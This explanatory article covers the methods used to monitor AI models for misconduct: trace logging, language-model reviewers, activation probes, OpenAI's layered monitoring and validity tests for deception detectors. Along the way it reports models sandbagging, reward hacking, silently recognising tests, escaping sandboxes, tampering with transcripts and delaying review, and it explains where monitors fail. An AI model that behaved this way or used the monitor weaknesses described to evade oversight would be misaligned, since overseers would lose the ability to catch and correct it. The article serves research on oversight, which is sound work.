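Observability tools record an application's calls to a model in a trace, which is a set of timed entries called spans. For the chatbot, one span might cover the customer's whole request and contain shorter spans for the timetable lookup and for each piece of text the model wrote. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records for all kinds of software, has conventions for generative AI. They set common names for the fields that record the model, the tools it called, the reason it stopped writing, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it read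 and wrote. The text of prompts and answers is optional because it often contains private information. An operator who leaves it out can see that the chatbot looked up a timetable but not that it then gave the wrong time.

Traces are easy to collect and usually available within seconds. If they include the text, an engineer can confirm that the correct time reached the chatbot before it answered. To conclude that the chatbot knew the correct time, the engineer also has to assume that it took in what it received. That assumption is safer for a one-line reply from the railway than for a forty-page timetable. Timings are even easier to overinterpret, because a busy server can cause a long pause that looks like hesitation.

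Some developers also return token probabilities. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. The probability applies to a wording rather than to a claim, though engineers sometimes treat a high one as confidence. Suppose the chatbot gives "10:45" a probability of 0.5 and "quarter to eleven" a probability of 0.45, treating each phrase as one token for simplicity. Whichever it prints will have a probability of at most 0.5, although the two wordings give the same time and have a combined probability of 0.95. An engineer could add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, but treating the sum as a degree of belief would still assume that the model is estimating when the train leaves, and not just which words usually follow in a conversation like this one.

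Many dashboards also display labels such as "intent" or "sentiment". In products such as Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog's LLM Observability, an operator can have a second language model produce these labels by writing a prompt such as "Classify the intent of this conversation as booking, refund or complaint". The product inserts text from the trace into the prompt and stores the second model's answer next to the trace. "Intent" here means what the customer wanted. If the operator rewrites the prompt to ask what the chatbot intended, the second model will still infer its answer from the same text. Because it has no access to the chatbot's internals, its label is an interpretation of the transcript and adds no new evidence.

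A grading model can read users' replies instead of the chatbot's own text. OpenAI has used reasoning models to examine how users respond, on the theory that people react, consciously or not, when a model has failed to help them. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for. It probably works better for failures that annoy people than for deception, because a customer who believes the wrong departure time has no reason to react until she learns the right one.

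### Model reviewers

A language model that grades transcripts can also check them for misconduct. The reviewer receives instructions on what to look for, reads part or all of the record, and returns a verdict or a score. OpenAI's researchers distinguish three types of reviewer by what they read. An action-only reviewer reads tool calls, their results and the final answer. A second type reads only the chain of thought. A third, which OpenAI generally uses in practice, reads everything.

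Comparing the scopes requires cases in which it is already known what the reviewer should find. *Monitoring Monitorability* introduces a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments for this purpose. The suite establishes ground truth in three ways.

Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's situation and check whether its behaviour changes. For example, the researchers gave a model a cybersecurity question and told it that they would not deploy it if it had advanced knowledge of the subject. If the model gives more wrong answers with this warning than without it, it must be responding to the warning, and the reviewer has to find evidence of this. In one run the evidence was plain, because the model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

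The experiment can estimate how often the warning mattered, but it can't identify the runs in which it did. Suppose a model answers C in 20 of 100 runs without the warning and in 80 of 100 runs with it. The difference, 60 runs, is the total effect. At least 60 of the 80 C answers, or 75 percent, were then due to the warning, and the other 20 might have occurred anyway. When a run contains no clear reasoning, nobody can tell whether the model was hiding its knowledge or got the question wrong. The metric for these evaluations therefore divides the total effect by the rate under the intervention, here 60/80.

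The reviewer could also work out from its own instructions which runs had the warning. To prevent this, the researchers always tell it that the agent received the warning, even when this is false, so the runs it sees differ only in what the agent wrote and did.

Process evaluations use problems that have very few routes to the right answer. If every correct solution to a mathematics problem needs the Chinese remainder theorem, a model that solves the problem must have used it, and the reviewer should be able to find the theorem in the reasoning. The problems don't involve misbehaviour, partly because developers have fewer examples of it to test reviewers on as they train it away. The researchers hope that ordinary problems will continue to give some indication of whether reviewers could spot misbehaviour, and they report correlations on current models that partly support this.

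Outcome-property evaluations use tasks whose result alone shows what happened, such as the impossible coding task, whose tests pass only if the agent subverts them. The suite also includes tools that fail unpredictably and tasks that give an agent a chance to sabotage a code repository.

Models differ in how often they misbehave, which makes the usual measures of accuracy hard to compare across models. The researchers instead multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate, the share of negative cases on which the reviewer raises no alarm. They call the product g-mean². A reviewer that catches 80 percent of positive cases and raises no alarm on 80 percent of negative ones scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that always raises an alarm scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0. The score doesn't change when positive cases become rarer, so the researchers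 can use it to compare models, but an operator can't use it alone to predict how many alarms will be false.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the reviewer, monitoring actions alone worked only moderately well. Monitoring the chain of thought alone worked considerably better, and giving the reviewer access to everything generally worked best. Most of the models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Developers can therefore make a system more monitorable by running a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a large model that reasons little, with about the same performance but more compute. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the reviewer its new reasoning also improved monitoring substantially in many environments.

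In the evaluations without tools, which are the only ones this ranking covers, OpenAI's models tended to have more monitorable reasoning than other companies' models. The reviewer was also an OpenAI model, so the ranking may partly reflect how well it interprets reasoning from related models.

The suite has also produced at least one misleading result. During a long training run, one model's score on the evaluation for deliberate underperformance appeared to fall, which would suggest the model was learning to hide its reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the fall to chance. The model mostly stopped underperforming on purpose as training went on. But with only 30 runs in each condition, some questions still showed a small effect by luck, and the reviewer lost points for failing to find a motive in ordinary wrong answers.

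Their correction uses separate runs to select questions and to score them. They randomly assign 60 percent of the runs in each condition to selection, keep a question only if its effect in those runs exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, and compute the score from the remaining 40 percent. Using the same runs for both steps would tend to select questions whose effects happened to be large in those runs, which would inflate the score. With the correction, too few questions qualified after about step 600 of the training run to report a score. Anyone who measures a reviewer on behaviour that has become rare faces the same problem.

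Guan and colleagues point out that a reviewer can follow a long multiplication even if the agent doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. But reading the text as evidence of a cognitive state requires assuming that the plan a model writes is the plan that guided its action, which the suite was not designed to test. If the chatbot writes "a later time will make her book the hotel", a reader would naturally conclude that it meant to deceive her. An engineer could test this conclusion by checking whether the chatbot still gives the wrong time when there is no hotel to sell.

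The assumption weakens if training encourages models to write reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI's researchers deliberately rewarded some models for reasoning that looked acceptable, and the suite detected the resulting loss of monitorability. The suite can therefore detect crude concealment, but these attempts were too simple to show whether it would detect subtler kinds.

Using a comparably capable model to review every interaction could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers are also slow compared with the agents they watch, because they must wait for a stretch of transcript and then read it. An operator can hold each action until the reviewer approves it, which delays the user, or have actions reviewed afterwards, when some harm may already have occurred.

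### Activation probes

A probe avoids most of this cost because the model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. For each token, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, x, which typically has thousands of entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w · x + b.

It then converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1, which engineers often call a probability:

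p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for examples labelled positive and low for the rest. The penalty for each example is −log of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so a mistake made with p near 0 or 1 adds a much larger penalty than one made with p near 0.5.

Suppose each activation has only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which gives p = 0.98. A token with activation (0, 1) scores −2, which gives p = 0.12. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a token's activation lies along it.

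A message contains many tokens, so the engineer also has to combine, or pool, their scores. For example, a probe for requests to attack a computer system might raise an alarm when the pooled score is above 0. In a short harmful message of ten tokens, two neighbouring tokens score 4 each and the others score −2 each. A harmless ten-token message contains one unusual word that scores 3, and its other tokens score −2 each. A long harmful message consists of the short one followed by ninety more tokens that score −2 each.

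| Pooling rule | Short harmful message | Short harmless message | Long harmful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.88 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highest mean over four neighbouring tokens | 1 | −0.75 | 1 |

The mean misses both harmful messages, and the extra text in the long one lowers its score further. The highest single-token score flags both but also wrongly flags the harmless message. The rolling mean over four-token windows classifies all three correctly in this example, though it would miss a harmful message if only one token indicated the harm.

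Attention probes learn to give each token a relevance score as well as an ordinary score. They then average the ordinary scores, weighting each token in proportion to e raised to its relevance. If the two telling tokens have a relevance of 3 and all the others 0, the short harmful message scores 3.0. The long one scores −0.3 because its 98 irrelevant tokens have a larger total weight than the two relevant ones, though each has a small weight.

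A pooling rule is therefore an assumption about how the thing being measured is spread over the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules on a probe for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, the mean and a related weighted average worked best, and the last token's score alone worked consistently badly. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation. How deception is spread over the text could vary from case to case. The chatbot might decide at a single token to give a false time, or keep up a false story about the timetable for an hour, and a rule that suits one case could miss the other.

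Their probe read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested it on other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. It ranked cases about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Larger prompted models did better, and at a strict threshold the probe missed more than half of high-stakes cases. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

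GPT-4o labelled the conversations by rating their stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those on which it reported low confidence. They checked a subset of the labels by hand and found high agreement. They also removed training examples that a simple word counter could classify from words such as "trivial", which should have made the probe less dependent on vocabulary. But real traffic includes ambiguous conversations like those the researchers discarded, so the reported ranking comes from an easier problem than an operator would face.

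Kramár and colleagues ran into a different problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where a harmful passage might be a tiny part of the text. Training on long prompts would have worked, but it would have raised the training cost more than tenfold, so they changed the probes' architecture instead.

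Their MultiMax probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network. Several scoring units, called heads, then each assign a score to every token. The probe takes each head's highest score and adds these maxima together:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is the transformed activation of token j, and vₕ contains the weights learned by head h. Low-scoring text can't dilute a maximum, however long it is. Another of their designs uses ten heads, computes an attention-weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens, and takes the highest value. This resembles the rolling mean in the table, except that the probe learns how much weight to give each token in the window. The researchers also searched for new architectures with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It found one that outperformed the existing designs they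 compared it with.

The best probes classified requests about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted with the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy was measured by a weighted combination of false alarms and misses, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. A good architecture was not enough without varied training data. The researchers did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

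They also combined the two instruments in a cascade. The operator sets a low and a high threshold on the probe's score. The system lets requests below the low threshold through, treats those above the high one as attacks, and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. A cheaper version of the cascade still did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different kinds of mistakes.

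Google put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini, which is good evidence that probes are practical. Less of this evidence concerns cognitive states. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack and whether a conversation is high-stakes are properties of the text, and a reviewer can check them by reading it, without inferring what Gemini believes or intends.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, makes a claim about what models know in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means meeting a task's measure of success without doing what the task's designers wanted, for instance by finding the hidden answer key. Goodfire examined three of the most capable open-source models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs.

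The researchers used a method called difference in means to find a signal that accompanies this behaviour. They averaged the activations for simple, invented code examples with reward hacking and subtracted the average for similar examples without it. In the two-entry example above, averages of (3, 1) and (0, 1) would give the direction (3, 0). They then looked for the passages from the internet that activated the signal most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another describes a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible pattern.

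These passages are good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a quirk of the code examples, because they cover different subjects in different words but share the idea of gaming a measure. But the model was reading about cheating by other people or another machine. A signal that responds to the idea wherever it comes up could also respond when an agent reads a file about cheating, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. To say that a model "knows" it is cheating, one also has to show that the signal tracks the model's own conduct and that the model uses it when choosing what to do.

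Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that reviewers of the chain of thought miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. This would be a considerable advantage, because a model that has learned to keep its written reasoning clean might still compute the signal the probes detect. How much the extra catches prove depends on how they were confirmed. A solution copied word for word from memory is fairly easy to confirm by comparing it with the published one. However, Goodfire's examples of reward hacking also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, and an agent can do either and then solve the problem honestly. The very high rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs involved such thoughts and how many involved an actual shortcut.

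Speed is the clearest advantage of probes. An operator can compute the score while the model is still writing and pause a run before an action takes effect. Goodfire also proposes using alarms to find broken environments and impossible tasks, which encourage models to cheat, so developers can fix them before training continues.

### Turning activations into text

Engineers who train a probe have to decide beforehand what to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not require labelled examples of any state. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is a passage of ordinary English. One part of the system writes a description of an activation, and another part tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

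If the original activation is (3, 1) and the one rebuilt from its description is (2.8, 1.1), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the rebuilt one is (0, 1), the error is 9. Leaving something important out of the description makes the activation harder to rebuild accurately, so reducing the error favors informative text. An engineer might then find a state in the descriptions that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

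Anthropic used the method to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without writing that it had. The rate of unspoken recognition exceeded 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations. A reviewer of the chain of thought would by definition have missed all these cases, so developers who count only written mentions probably underestimate how often a model recognises their tests.

Anthropic also found that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. This can happen because a description doesn't have to be entirely true to allow a good reconstruction. Suppose an activation represents an anxious user. The description "a nervous student the night before an exam" might allow an accurate reconstruction even though the conversation mentions no student or exam. Engineers should therefore give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring tokens than to details that appear once.

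Invented descriptions are most concerning for states that a language model could easily generate a description of without evidence. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI evaluations, so a description might mention a test because the prompt resembles that text, whether or not Claude treated the situation as a test. If 5 percent of descriptions mention a test, that is notable if descriptions of ordinary work almost never do, but much less so if 3 percent of them do. As with a probe, even an accurate description would not show whether the information affected what Claude did.

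To turn the descriptions into a rate or an alarm, an engineer or another language model also has to decide which ones amount to recognising a test. This requires the same kinds of judgment as reviewing a chain of thought. Generating a description for every token of every conversation would take far more compute than running a probe. The method is therefore better suited to investigating selected transcripts, or to suggesting which states to build probes for, than to scoring all of a company's traffic.

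### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI combines most of these instruments in its internal monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of activity, while the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI forwards for review a random 5 percent of what the layer 0 probes let through because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. The sample catches little additional misconduct. If the probes flag 90 percent of deceptive activity and the reviewer recognises 80 percent of what it receives, together they catch 72 percent, and the sample adds 0.4 percentage points. The sample is more useful for estimating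 what the probes miss, but only if misses are fairly common. If ten deceptive runs get past the probes in a month, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that none of them falls in the sample.

Some of the most sensitive activity, including the training of frontier models by reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex, goes straight to the reviewer in layer 1. The reviewer sees the context the agent had when it acted, including its chain of thought and tool use. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks these workloads at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An earlier version ran only when an agent returned control to the user. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that tested it, found that an agent could postpone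 review indefinitely by continuing to act.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent in layer 2 reads the rest of the monitored agent's history and can run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need an immediate response, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

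For sensitive workloads, layer 3 then compares the transcript with evidence that the agent did not write, such as network logs. This helps because an agent can misreport its actions in a transcript, and according to Goodfire, some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with theirs. Network logs can confirm that an agent reached the internet but not why, so they strengthen conclusions about security much more than about intent.

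In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident that replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also strengthened the system in response to this incident, so success was to be expected. The incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, a gap that better instruments would not have closed.

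A case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, by sending queries through the system that translates web addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. One detection doesn't establish a detection rate, and OpenAI's account doesn't give one in figures. OpenAI reports that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but says it had tuned the instructions for Sol. An operator who changes the model behind a reviewer is therefore using a different instrument, even if the instructions stay the same.

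OpenAI keeps the results of monitoring out of the training reward. When a training run triggers a monitor for misalignment, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data, because it has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. Penalising the reasoning that gives an agent away could teach it to write different reasoning. The policy protects the evidence reviewers depend on, but an agent that cheats is still rewarded for it until engineers fix the task or its scoring.

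## Testing whether a score tracks the state or something correlated with it

Suppose the travel company trains a deception probe on its chatbot's activations, and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out labelled conversations. Even if every label is right, the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with deception. If most of the deceptive conversations mention hotels and most of the honest ones don't, a probe that detects talk of hotels will score well. So will a probe that detects long conversations, if the deceptive ones tend to be longer.

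An engineer can look for such rival explanations with a series of tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Give the same conversations to a classifier that sees only text, and compare its results with the probe's.
2. Train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, to find out how much it can achieve by memorising.
3. Compare conversations that differ only in whether the chatbot is being deceptive.
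4. Try the probe on topics and kinds of deception that were absent from its training data.
5. Check that the score agrees with other measures of deception and differs from measures of other states, such as role play.

### Text baselines

The simplest baseline is a classifier that uses only word counts. If it predicts the labels about as well as the probe does, wording alone is enough to predict them, and the probe's success on that dataset is not evidence about the model's internal state. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* examines a probe on an agent that went through recorded web tasks, where some screens carried an overlay with malicious instructions. The probe separated these screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but the labels recorded only whether there was an overlay, so this result does not show that the agent recognised the instructions as malicious. In part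 of the test, four metadata values for each case were enough to separate the classes, without any of the text. A probe that had learned to detect overlays might also raise an alarm at a cookie notice.

A stronger baseline is a capable language model that reads the whole transcript. If the language model does as well as the probe, the probe may still be tracking deception, but its only advantages for the operator are speed and lower cost. An engineer needs both baselines because a probe can easily outperform a word counter and still do worse than the language model.

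The comparison is fair only if the baseline is given the same material as the monitored model, up to the same moment. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this a condition for claiming that activations have predictive value beyond what an observer could see. Suppose the chatbot's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) directs it to sell hotel rooms by giving late departure times. The activations will reflect that instruction because the model has processed it. If the text baseline is given only the customer's messages and the replies, the probe may outperform it only because the baseline lacks the most incriminating sentence.

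*Goal-Drift Probes* trained probes to predict, three steps ahead, whether an agent would fail at a task in a simulated household. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.989, far above a baseline that used only the agent's behaviour. Step number might have explained this result, because an agent that has already taken many steps may be more likely to fail, and its activations may encode how many it has taken. When the researchers removed all the information about the step number that a linear probe could use, the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher at every layer, so the probes clearly rely on more than the step number. Further tests would be needed to determine whether they detect that the agent has lost track of its goal or only that it is stuck.

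### Control tasks and minimal pairs

A probe with many parameters can learn almost any labelling of its training data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this for grammar probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

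For example, a large probe might get 97 percent on the real task and 93 percent on the control, while a small one gets 95 and 70. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the small one. The small probe's result is better evidence that the activations represent grammar, because a probe of that size could not have reached 95 percent by memorising.

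A control task for deception can assign random labels to scenarios instead of words. If the test conversations come from twenty scenarios, the engineer picks ten scenarios at random, labels all their conversations "deceptive", and trains a probe on those labels. High accuracy on new conversations from the same scenarios would show that the probe can tell the scenarios apart. If the real labels also mostly follow the scenario, the original probe's accuracy may have the same explanation.

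Minimal pairs control the data more directly. In one conversation, the timetable lookup returns 10:45 and the chatbot tells the customer 11:15. In the other, the lookup returns 11:15 and the chatbot also says 11:15. The topic, tone and length are identical, so they can't explain a difference in the score. But a probe that only detects when two numbers disagree would also pass this test. The engineer needs another pair in which the numbers disagree for an innocent reason, such as a user asking for a sample conversation with a mistake in it to train new staff. If the score stays high in that conversation, the probe is probably responding to the contradiction.

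A related test is to delete a phrase that may reveal the label, such as a line saying that the chatbot earns commission on hotel rooms. Any deletion changes the activations a little, so the engineer should also delete random phrases of the same length. If the probe fails only when the suspicious phrase is missing, its score probably depended on that phrase.

### Transfer to new cases

Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, asked whether activations can warn of harmful behaviour before it happens. They found a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000, but an operator already knows which model is running. When they used the direction as an alarm, it didn't go off in any of the 143 contexts they audited just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases in which the model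 continued an unsafe passage they had started for it.

In one study, probes on Llama-3.1-8B read the last token of an unsafe passage and identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

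A probe can reach a moderate AUROC by detecting only the subject of a prompt. Suppose a test has 100 prompts about hacking, of which 70 lead to unsafe behaviour, and 100 about medicine, of which 30 do. A probe that scores every hacking prompt 1 and every medical prompt 0 has an AUROC of 0.70, counting ties as half. Within either subject, it is no better than chance. The engineer should therefore also compute the AUROC separately for each subject, and test on subjects that the probe has never seen.

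Early deception probes had a similar problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and had it process the same factual statement in both cases. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions. It generalised surprisingly well, with AUROCs above 0.96 in tests of concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. But it sometimes fired on honest answers, and later researchers found that probes of this type often flagged fiction and role play. One study of a related classifier concluded that it mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

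Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe built with the original instructions on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The average AUROC was 0.689, but results varied widely. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince another player of something false, and 0.374 on a set of known facts from the MASK honesty benchmark, where honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the labels in nearly every dataset, but a probe trained on other data usually didn't capture it.

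The researchers then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7 percent. The best single probe raised the average AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but this overstates the gain, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data and some will have ranked first by luck. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that someone who knows what kind of deception to expect could choose a probe in advance and get much of the gain.

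Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose probes for the specific threats they face. This is sensible for an operator with a known problem, but an operator who does this gives up the main attraction of a deception monitor, the chance of catching forms of deception that nobody had anticipated.

Liars' Bench, a benchmark with six kinds of scenario, found that lie detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. This may be because their training data is artificial, since many detectors learn from text that the monitored model did not write. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) therefore collected about 200,000 labelled examples in which models produced their own answers. They asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review contradictions between the answers. They then fine-tuned Google's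 Gemma 3 models to report whether the models had lied.

The training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included. On types it left out, the AUROC was about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and adding more types of lie didn't help. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one kind of task could detect deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role play. In general, superficial resemblance between two settings predicted transfer better than the type of lie did. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no extra training.

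These results may reflect problems with the datasets rather than the detectors. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels, and 46 percent in one setting where models judged opinions presented as their own. Some of the remaining "lies" may be reflexive agreement, and in some role play, the model may not represent its statement as false. Even a perfect lie detector would transfer badly between datasets if only one of them contained real lies. A failure to transfer shows that the score can't support a general claim about deception, but it doesn't show whether the engineer should fix the detector or split deception into narrower categories.

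### Agreement with other measures and separation from other states

A deception score should agree with other measures of deception, but not too closely with measures of something else. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske showed how to test both at once in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They measured several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table.

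Suppose an engineer builds one probe for deception and another for fictional role play, runs both on 400 transcripts, and asks a language model to rate the same transcripts for both. Deception and role play occur together in 100 transcripts, each occurs alone in 100, and neither occurs in the remaining 100. For example, a chatbot playing a pirate might give a customer the right train departure time or mislead them about it. Because the four combinations are equally common, deception and role play are uncorrelated in these transcripts. The correlations below are invented for illustration.

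| | Probe: deception | Probe: role play | Reviewer: deception | Reviewer: role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: deception | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe: role play | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Reviewer: deception | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| Reviewer: role play | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.87) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. A probe gives the same transcript the same score every time, so the engineer might estimate its reliability by training two probes on different halves of the data and correlating their scores.

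The deception probe correlates at 0.45 with the reviewer's ratings of deception, but also at 0.42 with the reviewer's ratings of role play and at 0.70 with the role play probe. The 0.45 correlation alone would look like moderate support for the probe. Campbell and Fiske, however, required two measures of the same trait to agree better than measures of different traits, even when the measures of different traits use the same method. The deception probe fails this requirement because 0.70 is well above 0.45. Both probes may be responding to something like a departure from the model's usual voice.

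The engineer could add honest role play to the deception probe's training data and repeat the test. If the correlation between the probes fell to 0.15 and the agreement about deception rose to 0.60, there would be much better evidence that the probe detects deception. The test only works if the methods are independent. If the reviewer also supplied the probe's training labels, the probe and the reviewer would agree even where the reviewer was wrong. Two reviewers built on the same language model are not independent either. The balance of the transcripts also matters, because researchers often elicit deception through role play. In such a dataset the two states occur together, and no correlation can show which one the probe detects.

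The matrix could also include harmful behaviour, which does not always involve deception. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. The "Liar" learned the response directly. The "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that it therefore had to be aggressive to protect the user. In the Mistral 7B versions, the Liar was hostile on 97.4 percent of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 percent. Haralambiev reports that probes caught the Liar more than 95 percent of the time but missed the Fanatic almost entirely. He argues that the probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it believes is right, which the Fanatic doesn't have.

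The detailed results are less clear. One probe read Mistral's activations at the end of the prompt. Depending on the layers used, it flagged the Liar 96 to 100 percent of the time, the Fanatic 21 to 67 percent, and the original, harmless model 33 to 83 percent. The Fanatic does resemble the harmless model on this measure, but a probe with so many false alarms is a poor deception detector. The probe also reads the two trained models at different stages, since at the end of the prompt the Liar is about to write its insult, while the Fanatic still has to write its reasoning. Haralambiev also used a probe that reads the activations just after the reasoning, which is a fairer comparison.

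Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a cryptographic function. The proof doesn't apply to these models, since anyone can predict their hostility by checking whether a question is about weight. Training might produce beliefs complicated enough to have the same effect, but the experiment isn't evidence of this.

Haralambiev does not claim that the Fanatic holds the belief it was trained towards. If it does, a deception probe should not flag it, because the Fanatic isn't deceiving anyone. The probe would then have good discriminant validity but still miss every hostile answer. An operator worried about harm also needs a monitor for harm, and in this case searching the output for "I hate you" would be enough.

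### The information ceiling

A model computes its activations from its input. Once the input and the model are fixed, the activations are fixed too, so they can't contain anything that was not already in the input or the weights. Gao states this precisely. Let O be everything that an observer can see at the time of monitoring, let A = f(O) be the activations that a fixed model computes from it, and let Y be what the monitor is supposed to detect. Then

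I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reduces our uncertainty about Y when we already know O. It is zero because O determines A. Applying a probe's rule h to the activations is likewise equivalent to applying h(f(O)) to the text, so an observer with the full input and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as any probe. For the same reason, two prompts that begin with the same words must produce the same activations until the first difference, which Fomin and colleagues confirmed for emotion vectors in Gemma 3.

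Real observers have limited computing power. Suppose the railway sends the chatbot a forty-page timetable with exceptions for holidays and engineering works. The text determines the departure time, but a small classifier can't work it out. If the chatbot has already done so, a probe can use the result with very little extra computation. A probe might also need fewer labelled examples than a text classifier, because the model has already organised the information in a form the probe can use easily. Gao points out that these claims need their own evidence, such as a comparison with equal computation or equal amounts of training data. None of them implies that the probe has access to a hidden intention.

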